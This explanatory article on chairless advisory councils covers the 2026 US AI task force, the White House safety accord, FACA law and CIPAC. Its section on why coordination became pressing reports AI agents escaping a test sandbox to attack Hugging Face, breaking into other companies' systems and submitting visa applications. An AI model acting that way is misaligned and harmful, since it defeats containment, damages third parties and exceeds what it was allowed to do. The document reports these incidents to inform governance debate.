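# Advisory councils without a chair or decision authority for coordinating AI developers and governments

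## What an advisory council is and what it can be asked to do

An advisory council is a standing group that gives advice or arranges coordination but cannot bind its members or the government. Ministries, companies and research institutes have long set up such groups to pool the knowledge of people who work for different employers. In AI, the most relevant members are government officials and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A council may or may not have a formal leader. Its effectiveness depends a good deal on the job its founders give it and on who is required to consider its advice.

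### Neighbouring kinds of body

Four other kinds of body do overlapping work. An interagency task force consists mainly of officials from different departments, and its first job is to resolve disagreements within the government. One example is President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he announced in October 2026 to coordinate American AI policy. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes its mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A regulator has legal power to make rules or to punish those who break them. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has said that enforcement against AI wrongdoing would go through the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets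 path for study and reviews*.

A standards body writes technical specifications that anyone may adopt. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites a British register of about 254 AI standards in force or in preparation; the largest contributor is a joint committee of two international standards organisations, with members from 59 countries. Such standards are voluntary until a law or a contract gives them force. The European Union's AI Act gives standards some force by letting firms use them to show that their systems conform to it. A trade association belongs to the companies in an industry, which fund it to represent their shared interests. Officials may attend its events, but only as guests.

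A real body can combine features of several types. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the three companies' plan for a body of that name. It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American self-regulatory body that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The planned body therefore has the name of a standards body, the kind of founders who would be members of a trade association, and the model of a regulator whose member firms must obey it. It would be an advisory council in the sense used here if it only recommended practices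 and government officials joined it.

### The parts of a council

A charter fixes a council's purpose, members, procedure, reporting line and lifetime. The Cryptography Incident Review Group shows how much can be unclear without a full charter. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that the group's 21 members, academic and industry cryptographers serving in a personal capacity, launched it in November 2026 amid speculation that AI laboratories had found ways to break widely used encryption. They advise on how to disclose a break and warn those it affects. The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* cites CyberScoop's finding that the group's website does not explain how members will select incidents or publish findings, or whether they have any formal authority. In the United States, founding a council can also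 raise legal questions, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs groups that include outsiders and advise the executive branch.

The chair is the person formally entitled to set a body's agenda, run its meetings and speak for it. The convener is whoever calls a body together and can stop calling it, whether or not that person chairs it. King Charles III acted as a convener in December 2026, when he brought executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon to Buckingham Palace to launch a set of principles for AI. He has no power over these companies, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. He had nonetheless gathered industry figures once before, in September, at Dumfries House in Scotland. A convener can bring people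 together but cannot decide how senior they are. Anthropic, for example, sent its head of global affairs to the first meeting and a regional policy lead to the second.

A secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare papers, keep records and follow up between meetings. A group without one may rely on another organisation's. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, did this for AI. According to Kerry and colleagues, Japan proposed a study to the G7's digital ministers in 2016, and the project then passed to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has a standing staff and adopted its AI recommendations in 2019.

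Decision authority is the legal or contractual power to settle a matter so that others must comply. It differs from consensus, a rule under which a group adopts a text if no member maintains an objection. Even a unanimous recommendation may bind nobody, including the council's own members. The reporting line is the person or body that a council answers to and advises.

Advice can influence decisions even when the adviser has no authority to make them. One way to achieve this is an act-or-explain duty, which requires the recipient to follow the advice or give reasons for not doing so. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, proposes something weaker for an industry self-regulatory body. Public-interest groups and companies that use AI would advise on its standards and,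 if the body rejected their advice, could complain publicly or go to a government overseer. This is weaker because the advisers have to contest a rejection themselves, whereas an act-or-explain duty requires the recipient to justify it.

A second source of weight is the companies' belief that government will legislate or intervene if voluntary coordination fails, which political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy. The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary safety commitments, contains a mild version. Its text leaves open that the measures may in time become law or regulation, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports.

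### Four jobs

Founders may want any of four things from a council.

- Informing government. The six-member Africa Public Interest AI Council, for instance, will commission research and advise African governments on how AI affects democratic participation, according to The Standard's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*.
- Sharing warnings between companies. A developer might discover that its agents can break out of a common type of test environment, and tell its rivals before they run the same test.
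- Agreeing common practice. The signatories of the White House accord undertook to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes.
- Restraining a race. Developers might agree that any model able to exploit software flaws unaided must pass set safety checks before they develop it further; the law firm Holland & Knight gives this as one form that a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could take.

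These jobs make different demands on the members. To inform a government, a council needs access to the facts and a reason to report them honestly, which is difficult when the people who know most also have the most at stake. Warnings require a company to admit an embarrassing failure to its competitors. CNA reports that Emil Michael of the Defense Department, one of the American task force's leaders, is to develop ways for laboratories to give the government early notice of breaches and hacks. That notice would go to officials, so rivals might not hear of the problem in time. Members also need to consider what a warning should contain. The Block reports that Chris Peikert, a member of the cryptographers' group, has called on AI laboratories to report failed attacks on encryption as well as successful ones.

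Common practice looks easier to agree on, since most developers would gain from having one agreed way to run a test. They may still disagree with everyone else about what to test. Nguyen expects that companies left to themselves would measure whether AI can automate its own development, how capable it is in cyber, biological and chemical work, and how controllable it is. He thinks national security officials would care more about whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups about whether it leaks personal information. Much of what the council agrees on will therefore depend on who its members are.

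Restraint is the hardest job, because each developer does best if the others slow down and it does not. It is also the hardest to do without some joint arrangement. The first step in Amodei's proposal is to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access much like an employee's. This needs no agreement among competitors, and Anthropic committed to it alone. His second step is common limits on development, which no company can adopt by itself. American antitrust law is an obstacle to such limits. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a bare agreement to slow down as an illegal restriction of output.

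### Chair, authority and reporting line as separate features

Founders can change whether a council has a chair, decision authority or a reporting line without changing the other two, but discussions of "strong" and "weak" councils tend to conflate these features. A recent American case concerns only the reporting line. Staff at a Commerce Department centre for AI standards and safety were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. An informal request was enough to change whom the staff answered to, whereas creating decision authority takes a law or a contract.

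Three yes-or-no features give eight combinations, and five of them have a ready example.

| Body | Chair | Decision authority | Reporting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, of its board | Yes, over member firms | Yes, to the Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) | Yes, of its board | Yes, over the domain name system | None to a government |
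| Super Intelligence Force | Yes | No, it recommends | Yes, to the president and his chief of staff |
| CSIS AI Council | Yes, two co-chairs | No | None named |
| Cryptography Incident Review Group | None named | None stated | None named |

Some of these entries need explanation. An American agency once appointed ICANN's board. Kerry and colleagues explain that when the United States ended that arrangement, a new scheme made the board accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet", so its reports have no single recipient. The task force's reporting line to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, comes from Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, launched its AI council in 2022 with Microsoft's president and the heads of Accenture as co-chairs. CSIS's description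 lists chief executives, academics and former senior officials as members and names no official who receives their advice. The last row is based on the website of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which mentions no chair, though the members may well have chosen one.

The three combinations missing from the table all lack a chair and are rare. Two of them have decision authority, but a body that issues binding decisions usually needs someone to call the vote, sign the result and defend it afterwards. The third, a purely advisory body with a reporting line, is more plausible, though a minister who receives advice generally wants a single person to contact about it. No council of AI developers and government officials that expressly lacks both a chair and decision authority appears to have existed by early December 2026. The meetings that the accord's signatories promised could become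 one if officials joined and nobody chaired them. For now, evidence on how such a council would behave has to come from experiments and other fields.

### Why coordination became pressing in 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, and during testing they submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed him the same day. The government chose voluntary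 measures. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September, but no law compels them to keep it. Congress had passed nothing new by 30 November, when Amodei and Altman renewed their calls, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. On 3 December officials and the signatories set dates for the next steps. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

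An advisory council is one possible link between companies that ask for common limits and a government that has so far declined to impose them. It has doubters on both sides. Amodei, who did most to start the discussion, wrote in November that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complies, which is a serious objection to any council without power. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small firms cannot. A council of the largest developers would be open to the same charge.

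The first question is whether such a council needs a leader. In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former OECD official, writing after the United Nations Security Council had discussed AI, repeats the adage that when everyone is in charge, no one is. But a chair also controls the agenda, and competitors will care strongly about who that is. The next question is whether the council needs power to decide, or whether its members' own interests and the threat of legislation are enough to get its recommendations followed. Someone must also receive its advice: a president, a minister, the companies' own executives, or a body that can penalize those who ignore it.

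## The American arrangements of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the American government and the leading developers set up several loosely connected ways to coordinate on AI safety. Companies submit new models to the Commerce Department for review. Six companies signed a set of commitments with President Trump, and a task force of officials is following up on them while it prepares its own recommendations. None of these is an advisory council in the full sense, because officials and developers either work separately or meet without a standing body. The arrangements cover most of the jobs a council might have, though not restraint, and they are the best current evidence of what the two sides will accept when there is no law.

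### Voluntary model reviews

Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to give details of their models to a new division of the Commerce Department, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The department now manages a voluntary review process for new models. Curi reports that by early October, Anthropic and OpenAI had put top models through the process and Google had begun to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles had worked behind the scenes to encourage this kind of oversight.

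Each review concerns one company's model, so officials can learn about several developers without the developers talking to one another. Other companies benefit only if officials pass on what they learn. The process has no legal force, so a developer may decline a review and presumably may release a model whatever the reviewers conclude. It depends on continued support from people such as Bessent and Wiles, and the department's testing centre has no permanent director.

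### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump held a lunch at the White House for technology executives. He and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Daily Sabah reports that Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company, also attended, but he is not among the signatories. Nvidia is chiefly a chip supplier, so the signatories do not all represent frontier developers.

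"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard. The definition could matter later because a law using the term would need to specify which systems and companies it covered.

The accord describes four layers of control inside each company.

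1. Technical and operational controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
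3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the operating teams and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The design resembles how listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. The resemblance may be deliberate. Hindustan Times reports that Jay Clayton, who now leads the government's side of the work, has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as guides for AI. But financial auditors can compare a company's books with accounting rules that every listed company must follow, and the accord has no equivalent. Business Standard points out that it names no common auditor or single testing method, so two developers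 could each pass an audit after testing different things.

Every report in the four layers ends at the company's own board. The accord does not provide for sending copies to the government or the other signatories. A serious weakness at one developer could therefore be reported correctly through all four layers and repaired without anyone outside the company learning about it.

The promise of regular meetings on standards is the only part of the accord that applies beyond individual companies. Published accounts of the accord mention no chair or secretariat for these meetings, no rule for settling disagreements, and no officials as members.

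Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that their companies were committed to the controls whether or not anyone required them, but did not claim that the accord had legal force, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a significant step that should give people more confidence in each laboratory's technology.

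### The proposed ten-member committee

On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee the AI sector. The idea seems to have been at an early stage. That morning, Gold (2026) had written in *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* that it was unclear whether appointing an AI "czar" and forming a task force were White House priorities. Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force.

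Nobody in the administration appears to have explained publicly whether the task force is the committee under a new name. The known membership does not settle the question, because Hindustan Times names six officials and two outside participants from the reported charter, and there may be others. Most likely the task force replaced the committee, since it followed so quickly and no separate ten-member body had appeared by early December.

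Trump had spoken of a committee that would oversee an industry, whereas the task force coordinates the government's own policy and writes a report. Overseeing companies would have required either legal powers or the companies' consent, but the task force can finish its main work without either.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Early accounts differed on who would lead the task force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as its leaders. Curi describes Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, as a co-chair. The reported charter makes Clayton the sole chair, with Ferguson, Kupor and Emil Michael, the Defense Department's undersecretary for research and engineering, as vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, the previous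 AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside, which raises the question of whether FACA applies.

The Wall Street Journal and Politico reported on a copy of the charter before the White House had released details, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The copy covers risks to biosecurity, water supplies, financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services. It calls for a report within 120 days on subjects including civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation. The task force may also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, possibly through automated alerts. Politico found that several influential Republican senators had not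 heard of the plans before the announcement, which could be awkward if the task force recommends legislation.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter there, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. If the 120 days run from that date, its term ends on 12 February 2027. It also asked the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk, which Sacks will lead. CNA sets out how the leaders divided the rest of the work:

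- Michael leads a committee on reporting and response, which includes his work on early warnings from laboratories.
- Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure. He told Curi that he would start by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views.
- Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.
- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on carrying out the accord.

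The Department of Labor will receive the findings on jobs and the economy.

The reported membership includes no current executive of a frontier developer. The task force promised to "engage with frontier model developers" throughout its work, and Clayton spoke of staying "in dialogue with the frontier labs". The developers are therefore consulted, but they have no seat from which to add an item to the agenda or object to a draft. The task force has people who know the industry, including Kupor, who comes from Silicon Valley, but to learn about recent events inside a particular company, the officials depend on what that company chooses to tell them.

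In the week of the first meeting, the leaders warned AI companies that delayed notification, inadequate corrective action and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They were responding to the case of the Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The threat was somewhat weak, because the White House's account of the meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules, and bipartisan work on a Senate bill had stalled. Daily Sabah reports that Senator Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to return to the bill after the November elections. For the time being, a laboratory that reported late would risk official displeasure and whatever penalties existing law allowed.

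### The deadlines of 3 December

Task force officials met the six signatories on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reports that the task force's chairs and the company leaders jointly decided to set deadlines for four central goals of the accord. The accord listed Musk's company xAI, but the White House's list of attendees instead names SpaceX, another of his companies.

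The White House used verbs of different strength for the various steps. CNA quotes its statement at length.

| Date | Verb in the statement | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | "agreed" | Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls that monitor alignment |
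| 31 January 2027 | "committed to" | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "will aim" | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The second step requires the companies only to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls, according to a longer extract from the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The controls themselves, which are the first layer of the accord and the only one that acts directly on a model, have no common date, so a company could meet this deadline with a plan that stretches over several years.

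The commitment on the board committee, which sits at the top of the structure, has the weakest wording. If the companies only aim to hold that meeting, a developer whose committee first meets in March has not broken a promise, even though it has missed a target. The order of the steps is also a problem, because a company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have one month before its board committee is due to meet. The minimum standards that the auditor might use to judge the controls are due on the same day as that meeting. The first reviews are therefore likely to cover whether the right teams and documents exist, and will probably provide little evidence of whether the controls work.

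It is also unclear whether each company will write its own "minimum internal standards" or all six will adopt the same minimum. A shared minimum would be an achievement for the signatories' meetings, because outsiders could then compare audits. If each company writes its own standards, the companies would still lack a common testing method, as they did in September.

The dates are still useful because they make it possible to show that a signatory is late. The accord had no timetable before December. After 31 December, a journalist or a member of Congress can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. That pressure will weaken in mid-February, when the task force's term ends, unless Trump extends it. The officials who negotiated the dates may have less than two weeks to follow up on the January dates.

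Officials and companies at the meeting also responded to a current scare by jointly repeating the government's assessment that recent cryptographic discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An advisory council could do this well, since the companies know what they discovered with their models and the government knows which systems depend on the encryption. But such joint statements also carry a risk, because both the companies and the government had reasons to calm the public, and a reader cannot tell how thoroughly the companies examined the assessment before endorsing it.

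### Who leads, who decides and who reports

The arrangements differ in all the features that a charter would normally fix.

| Arrangement | Who leads | Who may decide | Who reports to whom | Role of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews | Commerce Department | Each developer, on whether to take part | Reviewers to the department | They submit models |
| The accord's four layers | Each company | Each company and its board | Internal teams and auditors to a board committee | They run the controls |
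| Signatories' meetings on standards | Nobody named | Each company for itself | Nobody named | Members |
| Super Intelligence Force | Clayton, with three vice chairs | The president; the task force recommends | Task force to Trump and Wiles | Consulted |
| Working group on the accord | Clayton and Cairncross | No power stated | Presumably to the task force | Consulted |
| Meeting of 3 December | No chair reported | Neither side can bind the other | No recipient named | Participants |

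The government's task force and its working group have named leaders who answer to the president, while the meetings among companies have no reported leader. The closest thing to an advisory council without a chair or decision authority is the 3 December meeting, where officials and developers produced an agreed text. It was a single meeting, and nobody has announced a schedule for more.

Even there, one of the two sides, the White House, exercised a chair's power to speak for the body. It published the statement of what the companies had agreed to do, committed to do or would aim to do. A company that remembered the discussion differently would have had to contradict the White House in public.

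The table also shows a gap between the accord and the task force. The auditors hired under the accord will know most about whether a developer's controls work, and they report to that developer's board. The officials who could recommend legislation report to the president. No standing channel connects the two groups. Michael's reporting system may become one, but it covers incidents such as breaches and hacks, so the government might not learn from it that an auditor had found a weak control if nothing had gone wrong yet.

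### The case for voluntary measures

Kupor has given the fullest defence of the administration's approach. He argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, because rules based on what legislators know now would soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. He told Curi that one result of the task force's work may be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies, but that it was too early to say.

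This is a good argument against rules that fix technical details, such as a list of compulsory tests, but a much weaker one against a law that made the accord's four layers compulsory. A duty to hire an outside auditor does not become obsolete when models improve, because the auditor can change the tests. The signatories accepted that codifying the steps might make sense. The task force's charter also allows it to consider a legal duty to report incidents, so the administration has not ruled out every kind of law.

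In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor also denies that voluntary means unsupervised, saying the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggests that auditors could report to boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. This goes further than the accord, which gives officials no right to see an audit. If the task force recommended such a right, it would address that gap, but a company could still refuse to share its audits unless a law or contract required it to.

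Kupor argues against slowing down because no "magical kill switch" exists that would make other countries stop when the United States did. Trump takes a similar view and has said that he does not want to work with Xi Jinping, China's president, on governing AI. This argument applies to proposals for restraint, but not to audits or incident reports, which take some of a developer's time and money without requiring it to stop work.

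Others in the administration are more sceptical of regulation than Kupor. Curi places Sacks and Michael in a camp that fears a slowdown or new rules would shield the frontier companies from competition. Sacks leads the study of risks and Michael designs the system for reporting incidents, so if a case for regulation emerges from the task force, the evidence will probably come from one of them. A sceptic in that position may look less hard for problems. But if Sacks's study did report a serious danger, opponents of regulation would struggle to dismiss it as the work of people who had always wanted rules.

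### Critics and the question of enforcement

Democrats in Congress criticized the task force as soon as Trump announced it. Representative Lori Trahan objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. Trahan's objection has some force because a body with a 120-day term cannot supervise commitments that have no end date.

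In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) makes a broader complaint about who takes part. She argues that a handful of executives and officials are making decisions of great consequence in private meetings, with no political accountability and with incentives that all favour speed. She cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards were in place. The poll does not show which safeguards people would choose, but it suggests that the executives and officials do not together represent the public's view. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations is more hopeful about self-regulation, arguing that it can work if the government and other affected groups are involved. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI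 task force*, reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation, which may test Nguyen's argument.

Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, raised the question of whether the accord could be enforced on the day of the signing, before anyone had seen its text. The accord sets no penalty for a signatory that ignores it and gives no one the job of declaring a violation. If a developer failed to hire an auditor by the end of December, neither the task force nor the other five companies could force it to hire one.

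One reply is that existing law can enforce some public commitments. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated broken public promises as deceptive. In 2011, for example, it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep their information private and then letting others see it. The same reasoning might apply to an AI company that publicly committed to an external audit and never had one. Clayton already relies on the FTC for enforcement, and the FTC's chairman is one of his vice chairs.

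The reply has limits. The FTC would need a promise that was clear enough to break and could mislead people about something that mattered to them. A promise to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" might qualify. A promise of "robust" controls would be harder to use, and a statement that a company "will aim" to hold a meeting would be close to useless. The law against deception also does not require a company to keep making a promise, so a signatory that openly left the accord would probably not be liable for deception over what it did afterwards. Ferguson would also have to act against a company that his own task force was trying to keep participating.

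Kupor and other officials put more weight on securities law. Curi reports that they believe outside audits and direct reports to boards have consequences as severe as traditional government oversight. Their reasoning is probably that once an auditor has told directors about a dangerous weakness, the directors can no longer claim they did not know, and the company risks a lawsuit if it gives investors a more favorable account. Kupor also cites product-liability law, which lets people harmed by a defective product sue its maker. Both kinds of law could make executives more careful. But investors sue over their losses, and a weakness in a model could endanger many people outside the company before shareholders lost any money. Product liability likewise arises after someone has been hurt.

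These laws may also give companies' lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises, because a regulator or an investor can sue more easily over precise ones. Officials who want to rely on the FTC therefore need to get specific wording at the meeting, while the companies still want something from the government.

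## Charter, membership and competition law

American law makes it easier to run a council without decision authority than one with it. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a group must normally meet in public if people outside government can block its conclusions, but it may meet in private if it only hears their views. Under antitrust law, competitors may share technical warnings and lobby together, but they may not agree to produce less. Founders who want confidential meetings and little legal risk therefore have a reason to leave out votes, vetoes and binding promises, even if they would otherwise prefer them.

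### Setting up a committee under FACA

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers any committee, council, task force or similar group that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless all the members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. A council that included executives of frontier developers would normally fall under it.

The responsible agency first writes a charter, which states the committee's purpose, duties, expected cost, lifetime and the official it will advise. Copies go to the agency's head, the relevant committees of Congress, the General Services Administration and the Library of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The committee may not meet until the agency has filed the charter. The agency must also balance the membership by point of view and by the committee's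 work.

Meetings are open to the public unless the agency has a legal ground for closing them, such as the protection of trade secrets or classified information. The agency must announce meetings in advance, keep detailed minutes and let the public see the committee's papers. A committee ends two years after it begins unless the agency renews it or closes it sooner, as the Department of Commerce explains in guidance for its staff. A council set up by the department, which already runs the voluntary reviews of new AI models, would have to follow these rules.

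The law also gives one government employee, the designated federal officer, a great deal of control over committee meetings. The officer calls each meeting or approves it in advance, must be present throughout, and can adjourn it whenever the public interest requires. The officer also approves the agenda, except for committees that advise the president.

A committee under FACA can operate without a leader among its outside members, but a federal officer still controls when it meets and, in most cases, what it discusses. FACA assumes that someone presides, because "the chairman" has to certify that the minutes are accurate. It does not say that this must be an outside member, and it allows the federal officer to chair the meetings. Members could therefore meet the requirement by taking turns or by leaving the job to the officer.

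A committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) may only advise unless a statute or the president provides otherwise, and a federal official must decide what to do with the advice. The charter therefore needs no special wording to withhold decision authority from the council.

### Why groups with less power can meet in private

Two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington explain which groups are not subject to these duties. Both arose from attempts to open a White House policy group to public scrutiny.

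In January 1993 President Clinton created a health care task force of cabinet secretaries and White House officials, chaired by Hillary Clinton. A large working group, mostly government employees but also some outside consultants, gathered information for it. The Association of American Physicians and Surgeons sued to get into the meetings, arguing that the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applied because the First Lady was not a federal employee. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), the appeals court treated her as the equivalent of a federal employee, which exempted the task force from FACA. It sent the question of whether FACA covered the working group back to the lower court for more facts.

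Most importantly for an AI council, the judges held that FACA applies when the government asks people for advice as a group, not as individuals. To decide whether a group was a committee, they looked for signs such as a fixed membership, a formal structure and a specific purpose. They reasoned that a committee's joint recommendation carries political weight that the same opinions would lack if given separately.

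An official could therefore invite six developers to a meeting, hear each one's opinion of a proposed test, and have a good argument that no advisory committee existed. That argument would weaken if the same six met every month, elected a chair and sent the official an agreed paper, though these features would also help the group produce useful joint advice.

*In re Cheney* (2005) concerned when outsiders who take part in a group of officials count as members of it. President George W. Bush had asked Vice President Dick Cheney to lead a group on energy policy whose formal members were all federal officials. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club, two campaigning organisations, alleged that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The court ruled against the organisations, holding that outsiders are members only if they have a vote on the committee's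 decisions or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto. Outsiders may attend, give presentations and change the officials' minds without becoming members.

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), officials can keep a group's meetings closed by denying outsiders a vote. Suppose ten officials meet weekly to write recommendations on AI testing, and a developer's chief scientist attends every time. If only the officials can approve or block the text, all the members are federal employees and FACA does not apply, even if the scientist suggested much of the text. If the scientist can block it, the group has an outside member and needs a charter, a balanced membership and public meetings. The same test applies to the outside participants in the Super Intelligence Force.

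A council without a chair would probably adopt its advice by consensus, since nobody would have the authority to settle disagreements. But consensus gives each developer a veto, so the developers would count as members under the ruling. These rules therefore make it easier for a conventional task force of officials to consult companies in private than for a council of equals to do so.

*In re Cheney* is also a less secure precedent outside the White House. The judges read FACA narrowly partly because a broad reading could interfere with the president's constitutional right to seek confidential advice. That concern carries less weight when a committee advises an ordinary agency. Congress has considered reversing the result through H.R. 2347, a bill to amend FACA that would have treated outsiders who regularly take part as members even if they had no vote. The House passed it, but it received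 no further action after reaching a Senate committee in March 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees*.

Developers can also stay outside FACA by running the council themselves. The Act covers a private group only if the government "utilizes" it, which the federal rules published in the eCFR define as "actual management or control" by the president or a federal officer. If the accord's six signatories hold their own meetings on standards and officials merely attend, FACA probably does not apply. But then nobody has to balance the membership or publish minutes. An official who tried to make the group more disciplined, for instance by setting its agenda, could bring it under the Act.

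### The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt an advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), so that it can meet confidentially without limiting outsiders' power. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first used this exemption in 2006 to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Its members were companies that run services such as electricity, water and banking, and the government bodies that work with them.

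DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council* (2006), the notice that created the council, explains why DHS exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). About 85 percent of the country's critical infrastructure was in private hands, and companies were reluctant to tell the government where it was vulnerable because they feared that open meetings would reveal this to attackers. FACA allowed closed meetings but required 15 days' notice, which is too long in an emergency, and companies worried about lawsuits over whether a meeting could legally be closed. DHS had refused earlier requests to use its exemption power, partly out of respect for open government.

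CIPAC had two main kinds of council beneath it. In each sector, companies and their trade associations formed a sector coordinating council, which chose its own members and ran itself. Officials from federal, state and local government formed a matching government coordinating council. Companies could meet on their own without following CIPAC's rules, but generally had to follow those rules when they met officials to agree on advice. In an emergency, the lead federal agency for a sector could set up a working group and chair it alone.

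CIPAC is an example from outside AI of a purely advisory council with no overall chair. It could discuss threats, plan responses and recommend policies, but it could not make decisions. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022) gave it "no authority to establish federal policy". The charter provided for chairs of the component councils and working groups, but none for CIPAC as a whole. CIPAC reported to DHS and other agencies.

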